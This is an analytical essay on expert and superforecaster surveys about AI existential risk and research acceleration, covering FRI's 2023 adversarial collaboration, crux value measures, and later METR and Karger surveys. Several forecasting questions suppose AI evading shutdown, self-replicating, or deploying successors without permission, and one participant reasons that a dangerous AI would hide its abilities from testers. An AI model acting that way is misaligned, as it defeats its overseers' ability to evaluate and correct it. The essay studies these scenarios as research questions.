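| AI progress is fast | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes |
| Alignment is hard and unsolved | Yes |
| Short-term incentives make developers incautious | Yes |

By this count, the summaries covered nine of the twelve arguments. The most important omission for AI acceleration is the skeptics' view that 2100 is too soon, though some concerned participants had clearly understood part of it. Quentin (all names here are aliases assigned by FRI) thought the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point was how much delay there might be in integrating AI into the economy. The skeptics left out the claim that survival would require many things to go right, but FRI quotes only one concerned participant making that argument in the survey.

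The skeptics also listed the argument that people should be very careful about extremely dangerous possibilities even when they are unlikely. The concerned participants seldom made this argument themselves, and the typical concerned participant didn't think catastrophe was especially unlikely. The argument is a sensible reason for caution, but a skeptic can accept it without raising their forecast. Some skeptics may have been restating their opponents' case in a form that fit their own beliefs.

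Others tried hard to take the opposing point of view. A skeptic called Blake wrote some answers in the voice of an exasperated opponent who complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The test was fairly easy, however, because naming three familiar arguments is much easier than predicting how an opponent would answer a new objection. FRI's own researchers compared the answers, without a scoring rule or blind judges. A stricter test would mix each side's genuine arguments with opponents' imitations and ask members of that side to pick out the imitations. FRI didn't directly ask participants during the project whether the other side understood them, but some volunteered that it didn't. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the opposing group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were not.

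Rosenberg and colleagues report "moderate evidence" in their summary, but "strong evidence" in their conclusion, that misunderstanding was not the main cause of disagreement. "Moderate" seems right. The skeptics could repeat the standard arguments for AI risk, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain their low forecasts. But participants may still not have fully grasped why the other side found its arguments convincing.

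### How far the risk forecasts moved

The two groups' medians did converge, but by how much depends on the scale.

| AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% | −5 points |
| Skeptic median | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.02 points |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.90 | 19.88 | down 20% |
| Odds ratio between the groups | 333 | 208 | divided by 1.60 |
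| Gap in log odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | down 8% |

Measured in percentage points, almost all of the change came from the concerned group. Measured in log odds, about two fifths of it came from the skeptics, because their move from 0.10% to 0.12% raised the odds by a fifth. Most of the disagreement remained on either scale.

The XPT provides a rough comparison. In the XPT, the odds ratio between AI experts and superforecasters on AI extinction fell by a factor of 1.57, nearly the same as the 1.60 here, although the 2023 participants spent far more time on AI and talked face to face. The questions and people differed, so this can't show that extra discussion is useless, but it gives no sign that the XPT failed to bring agreement merely because its participants hadn't talked enough.

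Many skeptics had argued that some people would survive almost anything, but this accounts for only part of the gap between the groups. FRI also asked about a less extreme disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%.

The most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant were much closer to each other than the two groups were overall. They started at 3% and 4% and ended at 2% and 2.4%, respectively.

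### Who changed their forecasts, and why

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and five kept them the same. If each of the six had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six going down would have been 1 in 64. But the same two months of news could have influenced all six, and regression to the mean could also have lowered the forecasts of a group chosen for high ones.

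The reasons they gave were mostly about the news. The participant whose forecast fell most, from 60% to 30%, cited a shift in public awareness and a statement by leading figures in AI, which made a slowdown in AI research seem more achievable. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people had taken the risk more seriously than expected. A third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which now seemed somewhat likely in the EU and the US. FRI counts this change as a response to policy too, though the project may have prompted some of the thinking. These three changes account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's forecasts fell in total.

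The participant who went from 25% to 20% was the group's median both times. If that person had stayed at 25%, the median would have too, despite everyone else's changes. So nearly all of the convergence in percentage points came from one participant, who was reacting to events outside the study.

The other three gave different reasons, or none. One went from 65% to 55% and partly credited the forum discussions, which had drawn their attention to futures in which AI takes over without humans dying out immediately. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that *Homo sapiens*' record of driving other human species extinct was less bleak than expected. The last went from 4% to 2.4% without explanation.

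The skeptics' forecasts moved in no clear direction. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one made no change. The eleventh corrected a typing error, which explains the very large apparent rise in the group's lowest forecast. The group's median rose slightly, but its mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Some skeptics came to take particular dangers more seriously. The one who ended at the median, 0.12%, had become less sure where AI development would lead over 77 years, and thought AI might prove so useful that people would deploy it where it could do great harm. Another rose from 0.4% to 1.1% out of concern that conflict might arise during a transitional period in which AIs have growing control over people but aren't yet clearly superior.

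Others changed their forecasts because they had re-examined the question. One skeptic went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came much later. While preparing for a call, this participant worked out that output below $1 trillion would imply the deaths of at least 85% of the population, and lowered the forecast to 0.2%.

The most worried skeptic, who started at 3%, is perhaps the clearest case of discussion having only a temporary effect. This participant raised one part of the estimate after discussing instrumental convergence and learning that someone else put the risk higher than expected. But the participant kept thinking after the project formally ended, came to expect that regulation would hold back open-source AI and slow the technology, and finished at 2%.

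One skeptic raised a forecast after considering how it might change later. On a call, this participant guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would lead them to revise it, almost certainly upward. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later, weighted by likelihood, so anyone who expects to move up on average should move up now. The participant raised the forecast tenfold, and later raised it tenfold again with what they said was very little logic. The final forecast was 0.0001%.

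So a few participants did respond to something in the collaboration, but none of them cited an opponent's argument that had overturned their general view of AI risk.

Academics who try adversarial collaboration in their own research also rarely give up their original theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave more complicated answers. One said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. FRI's participants had no such studies to run. They could agree on what evidence would matter, but most of it wouldn't be available until years after the project ended.

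### Transformative growth by 2070

The growth question relates more directly to AI acceleration. FRI measured the 15% rise in world GDP against the highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a recession alone would not count.

All 22 participants answered. The concerned group's median was 43%, with forecasts from 15% to 75%. The skeptics' median was 2%, with forecasts from 0.1% to 11.2%, so the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. The medians are 41 percentage points apart, a bigger gap than on existential catastrophe, but the odds ratio is about 37, far smaller than the initial 333 on catastrophe. The skeptics' median is close to the 3.75% that the median superforecaster gave in the survey after the XPT, which isn't surprising, since nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters from that tournament.

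The two sides were much closer about the next few years. FRI asked participants to spend no more than ten minutes estimating the probability that US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The concerned group's median was 25% and the skeptics' was 10%, an odds ratio of 3. But 4% growth in one country is a far lower threshold than 15% growth worldwide, and one participant pointed out that the US had reached 4% in the late 1990s. The smaller gap may come from the lower threshold as much as from the shorter period.

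FRI's appendix on the growth question quotes participants on what such growth would mean for AI risk, but not on why they thought the growth was likely or unlikely. Participants' discussions of how quickly AI would advance give a better idea of their reasons.

Skeptics doubted that new technology would spread quickly through the economy. Ash pointed out that adoption takes time, and that anything an AI invents would also take time to deploy. Blake thought forecasters underestimate how attached people are to old technology and how long generational resistance can slow change. Gus expected AI to need conceptual breakthroughs, not just larger models. Vincent, a concerned participant, summarized the skeptics' case by writing that growth this fast would require developments far beyond anything seen before, everywhere in the world.

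Concerned participants put more weight on AI speeding up its own development. Xander argued that automating research and development would create a feedback loop, and that AI researchers could cost much less than human ones. Ume thought that cleverly combining existing methods might be enough to reach superintelligence if computing power kept growing. Quentin and others argued that an AI could do a great deal without robots by working through people or computer systems. They were discussing danger, but their argument also weakens the claim that slow progress in robotics would hold back everything else.

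The participants also disagreed about whether transformative growth would be a bad sign, but the division wasn't simply between the concerned group and the skeptics. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of existential risk if it happened, eight would lower it, and four would leave it unchanged. In the concerned group, six would lower it and five would raise it. Among the skeptics, five would raise it, two would lower it, and four saw no connection.

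Vincent and Stella, both concerned participants, disagreed about how transformative growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Vincent put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that economically useful AI and extremely dangerous AI probably have a lot in common. Stella put it at 1% with such growth and 19.8% without it. She had read the question's detailed definition, which excludes anything produced by AI outside human control. In a world that met the definition, people would therefore have already learned to control very powerful AI, and a later catastrophe would require their methods to fail on newer systems.

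Stella's reading is correct, and it also affects the concerned group's headline median of 43%. Someone who expects AI to escape human control and then build very quickly would not count that as transformative growth, so the median may understate how likely the group thought an AI-driven surge in production was.

The skeptics were divided for similar reasons. If transformative growth occurred, Ash would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean would lower it from 1% to 0.7%. Flint was one of the four who saw no connection, and thought extinction would come from serious misalignment regardless of economic growth.

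Across all 22 people, forecasts of growth and of existential catastrophe had a correlation of 0.72. This doesn't show that belief in fast growth leads to belief in catastrophe. FRI chose the two groups to be far apart on catastrophe, and they were also far apart on growth. That alone would produce a high correlation, even if the two beliefs were unrelated within each group.

FRI began asking about growth early in the project, but Rosenberg and colleagues report only one set of growth forecasts, whereas they compare forecasts of existential catastrophe before and after the discussion. It is therefore unclear whether two months of discussion narrowed the gap in growth forecasts, widened it or left it unchanged. The changes in the risk forecasts don't resolve this, because several participants made them for reasons, such as new interest in regulation, that could easily have left their growth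 forecasts unchanged.

### When AI would overtake people

Although their growth forecasts were far apart, the groups agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists.

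FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. Not everyone thought such a change would be bad. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never". The skeptics' median is imprecise, since one or two different answers could have moved it a long way, but they clearly expected a long interval between AI outperforming people at most thinking and AI displacing them as the main force.

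In written comments and follow-up calls, skeptics said the last 5% of tasks might include many important ones, as self-driving cars have shown. They also said physical skills, which an AI would need to take control of resources, could lag well behind cognitive ones. Training data might run out, and people might decide not to deploy powerful AI or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. AI that nobody deploys can't add much to GDP, which helps explain how a person could expect powerful AI this century and still give transformative growth by 2070 a 2% chance.

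The risk forecasts were also closer over a longer time horizon. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of more than half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a median of 35% for one of these happening before 2100, and the skeptics 7.6%. For the period from 2200 to 3023, the concerned group gave 1% and the skeptics 20%. Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group's total was about 40% and the skeptics' about 30%. FRI asked these questions only once, so the similar totals don't show that discussion brought the groups closer.

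In the same survey, the concerned participants gave a median chance of 38% that by 2100 people would have deployed powerful AI and typical well-being would be above 8 on a ten-point scale. The median country scored about 5.7 at the time of the survey. The skeptics gave that outcome only 13.5%. They thought it more likely, at 25.5%, that powerful AI would leave well-being between 4 and 8, while the concerned group gave that a 10% chance.

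## Cruxes, or future evidence each side said would change its mind

The skeptics and the concerned participants still disagreed when the 2023 collaboration ended, but they could say what future evidence would change their forecasts. Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues found that learning the answer to the best question would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

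### What an answer is worth to one person

Participants spent at most ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each crux, *C*, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, *U*, would be if it did. FRI then worked out their probability of *U* if the crux didn't happen, since their other answers determine it:

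P(*U* if not *C*) = [P(*U*) − P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*)] / [1 − P(*C*)]

Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to change their forecast of *U* on learning what happened with *C*. FRI measures this with log scores. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, and VOI is the improvement in that score that a person expects from knowing the answer to the crux:

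VOI = P(*C*) × KL[P(*U* if *C*), P(*U*)] + P(not *C*) × KL[P(*U* if not *C*), P(*U*)]

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

KL[*p*, *q*] = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

The published figures use base-10 logarithms. FRI chose a logarithmic measure because, in its view, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

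Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts *U* at 20%. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. The two KL terms are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, and weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217 to Alice, so this crux is worth about 2% as much. The concerned group's best questions were worth about as much to its median member as this crux is to Alice.

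Expressing a question's value as a percentage of a perfect answer's value helps compare the two groups, because a perfect answer is worth less to someone who is already nearly certain. It is worth 0.0034 to a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1%, compared with 0.24 to someone at 25%. For each participant's best question, FRI found a median of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

A crux can have a low VOI even if it would greatly change someone's mind. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. If that happened, the median skeptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would rise to 1.3%, more than ten times its starting level. But the median skeptic gave the two disasters only a 0.25% chance of happening, so learning the answer had almost no expected value.

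### What an answer is worth to two people

Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once a crux resolves. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if its VOD is negative, meaning that resolving it should leave the two people further apart on average.

VOD = *D*(now) − [*w* × *D*(if *C*) + (1 − *w*) × *D*(if not *C*)]

*D* is the disagreement between two people with forecasts *a* and *b*. FRI calculates it by adding the KL divergences in both directions, KL[*a*, *b*] + KL[*b*, *a*], which simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds. The weight *w* is the probability that the crux happens. The two people usually disagree about this probability too, so FRI pools their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

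Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. The crux is whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Blake gave this a 15% chance (odds of 0.176) and Yael gave it 31.5% (odds of 0.460). The geometric mean of those odds is 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%.

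| | Blake's risk forecast | Yael's risk forecast | Gap in points | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Weighted average of the two outcomes | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The expected gap is 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 because they applied the 5.35% reduction in *D* to the original gap of 22.7 points, but *D* and the gap in points don't shrink by the same proportion. Averaging the gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point, or 4.6%, and the published calculation gives 1.2 points, so both reductions are about 5%.

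The gap between Blake's and Yael's forecasts is expected to narrow because the evaluators are more likely not to find the capabilities, which would make Yael less worried. If they did find them, Yael's forecast would rise much more than Blake's, and the gap would widen by more than seven points.

The expected gap also depends on whose probability for the crux one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's possible rise and fall cancel out. With Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9. If two people give any crux the same probability, they can't expect its answer to bring them closer, either in percentage points or by FRI's measure. On average, each person's forecast will stay where it is, so the average distance between them can't be smaller than it is now.

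For a crux to be convergent, the two people must therefore disagree about its probability. Ideally, they agree about what each answer would mean and disagree only about which to expect. Flint and Riley came closer to this than Blake and Yael did. Flint, a skeptic, gave the evaluators' finding a 1% chance, while Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%. Learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement.

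### Why a skeptic cannot expect to become much more worried

The cruxes look weak partly because a forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts a person might hold later, weighted by their probability. Suppose a skeptic forecasts 0.1% and thinks there is a chance *q* of later forecasting 1% or more. Even if the skeptic's forecast would otherwise fall to zero, the average is at least *q* × 1%. That average must equal 0.1%, so *q* can't exceed 10%.

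The realistic limit is much lower, since few skeptics would lower their forecasts to zero after a few uneventful years. If the forecast would otherwise settle at 0.09%, the chance of it reaching 1% is at most about 1.1%. The chance of it reaching 20%, where the concerned group's median ended, is at most 0.5%, even if it would otherwise fall to zero.

The same rule allows a concerned participant much more movement in the other direction. Someone at 20% can consistently give up to an 81% chance of later falling to 1% or below, as long as their forecast would rise to near certainty in the remaining cases. So a skeptic and a concerned participant can both expect that the concerned participant will probably become less worried. But they can't both expect to settle on a figure between their current ones, because the skeptic would then have to expect a large rise in their own forecast.

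When it announced the study, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that if people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because they would already disagree less if there were. The case of Flint and Riley shows that this isn't always true, since two people can differ greatly about the probability of an important event. But it does explain why expected VOD can be low even when people are willing to change their minds. The median skeptic's risk forecast would have been ten times higher after the evaluators' finding than without it, but that person gave the finding only a 1% chance.

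### Which answers would bring the groups closer

FRI calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The evaluators' question was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The question that came second, about an AI that writes and deploys better AI without permission, was best for seven pairs.

Most participants in both groups thought the evaluators' finding would be bad news. Two skeptics would raise their estimates to 5%, Kim from 0.02% and Gus from 0.5%. Kim reasoned that a self-replicating AI could act like a virus that nobody can track down.

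But two concerned participants would become much less worried. Ume's forecast would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system would be foolish to demonstrate these abilities to its testers while it was still too weak to take over, so a system that did demonstrate them would probably be aligned and cooperating with the test. Others in the concerned group thought that such a finding would prompt governments to act or show that testing was working well.

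The concerned group gave the finding a median chance of 25%. By that estimate, the skeptics stand to learn much more from this question than they expect. When FRI combined the changes skeptics said they would make to their forecasts with the concerned group's probabilities for the crux, the median value to skeptics of learning the answer rose about 120-fold. FRI suggests that gaps of this kind give the two sides an opportunity to bet.

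The second-largest VOD came from a question that bears more directly on AI acceleration: whether, by 2030, the computing power needed for the best performance on a major AI benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month. Participants mostly took such a drop as a sign that AI had found ways to improve itself. The concerned group gave it a median chance of about 15% and the skeptics 2%. But the question's median effect was only 1.4% of the disagreement, smaller than that of several other questions, including one on whether a robot could assemble a complicated model car.

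### Which answers would drive them apart

Transformative growth by 2070 was a strong divergent crux. It would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 5%, mainly because participants disagreed about whether such growth would be a good or bad sign. It was also the most informative question for the concerned group, with a median value 8.9% that of a perfect answer.

Vincent and Stella read such growth in opposite ways. Pairing each of them with Ash, a skeptic, in the same way as Blake and Yael, shows how this works. Vincent put the risk at 60% with transformative growth and 13.9% without it. He gives such growth a 35% chance and Ash gives it 2%, for a pooled probability of about 9%. Transformative growth is therefore unlikely, and its absence would make Vincent less worried, so the expected gap between him and Ash falls from about 30 points to 18.

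Stella puts AI risk at 1% if transformative growth occurs and 19.8% if it doesn't. She gives such growth a 52% chance, but pooling her forecast with Ash's lowers that to about 13%. At the pooled probability, the likely outcome is no transformative growth, which would make Stella more worried, and the expected gap between her and Ash grows from about 10 points to 17. Whether growth statistics can settle the argument about AI risk depends on what each side thinks growth would mean.

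The most divergent crux, which works like Stella's case, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of existential risk had halved. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance and the skeptics 3%. If it didn't happen, concerned participants would become more worried, while most skeptics wouldn't change their forecasts either way. The median pair's expected disagreement would grow by about 10%. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was about whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

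The answers to other questions would have made almost no difference. The median participant in each group assigned no value to learning whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. More than half of each group saw this as irrelevant to AI risk, some because they didn't think growth and catastrophe were clearly connected, and others because they didn't think 4% growth was surprising enough to be evidence about AI. The median participant also assigned no value to learning whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment, or whether AI would write hit apps and journal review articles on its own.

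All of these measurements concern existential catastrophe. Several years of 4% US growth might well change someone's forecast of 15% world growth by 2070, but FRI didn't ask participants how it would affect that forecast. The study therefore identifies what would matter in the dispute about danger, but not which evidence would reduce forecasters' disagreement about acceleration itself.

### The 2023 questions in December 2026

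Four of the questions concern what AI can do or how fast it improves. The risk forecasts below are group medians, and Rosenberg and colleagues took each median separately, so the two figures in a cell may come from different people.

| Question, due by 2030 | Chance: concerned, skeptics | Concerned risk forecast if yes, if no | Skeptic risk forecast if yes, if no | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes bug-free code of over 10,000 lines | 65%, 70% | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% | Not settled |
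| AI is responsible for solving a famous open mathematical problem | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.75% | 0.12%, 0.10% | Yes in substance |
| AI writes and deploys better AI without being asked | 10%, 2% | 30%, 20.7% | 0.21%, 0.10% | Not settled |
| Needed computing power falls a hundredfold in a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23.1% | 0.30%, 0.10% | Not settled |

The mathematics question listed the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of it found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical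 step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, in September.

The 2023 wording counts an AI as "responsible" if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that prompts to it identified the key pieces of the solution. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A proof that depended on the AI's suggestion fits the plain sense of the question, so the answer is effectively yes, though there is no formal ruling and a strict panel could object that a person supplied some of the key pieces.

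Both groups had thought this unlikely, though the skeptics had given it twice the chance that the concerned group did. The skeptics had also thought reliable AI coding slightly more likely than the concerned group had. So people who expected little danger from AI didn't necessarily expect slow technical progress, at least on questions like these.

Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The participants' 2023 figures suggest that most would have said no. The median skeptic saw no value in knowing whether AI would solve such a problem, and the median concerned participant gave it 0.3% of the value of a perfect indicator. The concerned group's median risk forecast was slightly lower if AI solved such a problem than if it didn't. Such a proof seemed improbable in 2023, but now that it exists, it should leave this disagreement largely unchanged.

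The answer to the coding question depends on what "reliably" means. The Riemann proof is far longer than 10,000 lines, and computers have checked all of it. But one proof in a language designed for checking doesn't show that an AI can regularly write ordinary software of that length without bugs. A yes would have meant little to the skeptics anyway. The concerned group's median risk forecast given a yes was 25%, the same as its initial forecast. A failure to write such code by 2030 would be more informative, because it would suggest slower progress than the group expected.

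The third question, about AI writing better AI, is the one most relevant to self-accelerating research. For the answer to be yes, an AI must write software that is better at writing AI software, without being asked, and deploy it without permission. The AI assistance that METR tentatively credits with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't count, because the researchers asked for it. The question tests for a loss of control as well as for speed, which may be why nearly everyone in both groups agreed that a yes would be a bad sign.

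The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't resolve the efficiency question either. Xander, a concerned participant, estimated in 2023 that efficiency was improving about tenfold every two years. At that rate a hundredfold gain takes four years, and at twice that rate it takes two. The question requires that gain in a month, so the correct answer could still be no even if research accelerated dramatically.

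### How far to trust the stated changes

Most of these figures come from forecasts that participants made in ten minutes or less, and some changed a lot when participants spent longer. In the quick version of the question about two escalating disasters, the concerned group's median risk forecast if they occurred was 37%. It was 17% when participants spent about an hour on the question, so the disasters went from raising the group's risk forecast to lowering it. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. On the evaluators' question, the concerned group's median probability of a positive finding was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one, though the wording was nearly the same.

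Some participants also gave probabilities that contradicted each other. If a skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives a crux a 5% chance of happening, and says the risk would be 5% if it did, that scenario alone contributes 0.25%, more than the skeptic's total. FRI asked participants to correct such answers and dropped six sets that remained incoherent. It dropped seven more that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100% if the crux didn't happen, which it took to be mistakes. The thirteen dropped sets were only 2% of the 647, but four of them concerned whether superforecasters would become more worried, the question that ranked highest for the skeptics.

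The rankings are fragile because each group had eleven people. FRI tested the order by drawing repeated random samples from its own participants. Transformative growth stayed near the top for the concerned group almost every time. Among the skeptics, the superforecasters question ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the samples, and the order of most of the rest was largely noise.

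Two people may also picture different events when they read the same question. James, a skeptic, pointed out that an AI could meet the evaluators' criteria only barely and without harming anyone. A more worried participant may imagine an AI that resists a powerful government's attempts to shut it down. The two would then report different changes to their forecasts, even though they might react identically to the same real event.

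FRI didn't ask what participants would think if several cruxes happened together, so nobody can add the separate effects to estimate how much of the gap all the evidence of the 2020s might close. For example, an AI that can evade shutdown and one that deploys its own successors would probably appear in the same future. The second discovery might then add little to the first, or the two together might alarm people much more than either alone.

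There is some evidence that people's forecasts don't change as they say they will. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts. Their median risk forecast was 21% whether or not the US government required testing before deployment. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project, citing policy and public attention. The group gave mandatory testing an 80% chance by 2030, so perhaps they already expected the policies but were surprised by how soon governments and the public began to react. A yes-or-no question about 2030 can't show how that surprise affected their forecasts.

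## Whether the groups disagree about acceleration itself or about its effects

FRI's 2023 cruxes were about catastrophe, so they couldn't show where forecasters disagree about acceleration. That disagreement has three parts: how capable AI will become, whether capable AI will speed up AI research, and what faster progress would do to society. Two later surveys separated these parts by asking people to suppose that AI had reached a certain level and then forecast what would follow. Experts and superforecasters came closer to agreeing on whether progress would accelerate when they supposed that AI was very capable, but when they assumed rapid progress, they still disagreed about what it would do to the world.

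### How the 2025 pilot defined acceleration

In August 2025, METR published the results of its pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, which measured AI progress in effective compute. Effective compute measures the difference between two models as how much more computing power developers would have needed to match the later model with the algorithms they had when they built the earlier one. This assumes they would have had about three months to adapt those algorithms to the extra computing power.

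Someone also has to decide when two models perform equally well. Earlier research compared how well models predicted text, but this comparison misses improvements made after the initial training, such as those behind reasoning models. No single benchmark can fairly compare models of very different ability. The pilot therefore used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value, using benchmarks and other investigations.

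Participants gave the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning six years of growth at the 2018–2024 pace within two years. The last two-year period that counts is 2027–2028. Growth from any source counts, so the answer could be yes because companies bought far more chips, even if AI had automated no research.

Without a surge in chips, the threshold is very hard to reach. Suppose, with invented figures, that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each quadruple every year, so effective compute grows 16-fold. At triple the pace, it would grow 16³, or 4,096-fold, a year. If computing power still only quadrupled, algorithms would have to become 4⁵, or 1,024, times as efficient each year, which is five times their usual pace. Both groups thought that computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly and that improvements made after initial training were the most likely to speed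 up.

### How close the groups were on acceleration

| Chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 | Overall | If AI beats human researchers at month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 18% |
| Gap in percentage points | 12 | 2.5 |
| Odds ratio between the groups | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Even when participants made no assumptions, an odds ratio of 2.9 is small compared with the ratios for existential risk in the 2022 and 2023 studies. Most of the remaining gap closed when participants assumed that AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Nearly all of the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts.

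The experts' median hardly changed. An expert who held both median views must either have been almost sure that AI would reach this level or have thought that reaching it was weak evidence about whether progress would triple. A superforecaster who held both of that group's median views could give AI at most a 44% chance of reaching it, since 44% of 18% is about 8%. Medians from different questions may come from different people, so these comparisons only hint that the groups' disagreement about acceleration was partly about how capable AI would become.

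Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration in progress was unlikely, even if AI outdid human researchers on these projects.

Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI outperformed humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. One participant gave it at least a 50% chance, but expected some of the improvement to come from training aimed at the test. Another thought RE-Bench didn't test the novelty and open-ended planning that would matter most for speeding up research.

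Participants also considered a scenario in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that scenario, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. So the near-agreement in the table depends on which achievement people imagine. METR concludes that success on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from eighteen participants. METR calls the results suggestive and some of the medians fragile, because on several questions participants differed by several orders of magnitude. It also warns that the eight experts don't represent AI experts in general.

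METR does not describe any exchange of views between the participants, so the superforecasters' ten-point rise is a prediction about how they would respond to evidence rather than a response to anything an expert told them.

### Why assuming acceleration didn't settle the rest

The same people disagreed far more about the effects of acceleration. METR and FRI asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. They chose these as rough signs of extremely fast growth or serious instability. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The odds ratio between the groups was therefore at least 44 for each event, compared with 2.9 for acceleration itself.

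Participants then made estimates assuming that a threefold or even tenfold acceleration had happened. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which widened the gap between them in percentage points. For example, if one group went from 18% to 36% and the other from 0.5% to 1%, the gap would grow from 17.5 points to 35.

Participants' written reasons show that they pictured different AI systems even when they assumed the same acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that. They also doubted that such AI would be likely to transform energy use or cause a disaster on that scale, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. So some of the apparent disagreement about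 effects is about capability.

The energy questions also set a high threshold for counting someone as expecting large effects. A person could expect the world economy to grow by 15% in a year, which would be unprecedented, and still be confident that energy use wouldn't double. In 2023, FRI's skeptics and concerned participants disagreed widely about growth of that size, although both groups thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100.

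### Growth forecasts for a world with very capable AI

The 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues put more ordinary economic questions to many more people. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters, as well as members of the public. The AI experts worked at AI companies or studied AI policy. Participants took eight hours on average to complete the survey. Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts contacted finished it, and the economists who did were younger, less often cited and more often based in Europe than those invited. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and location made little difference.

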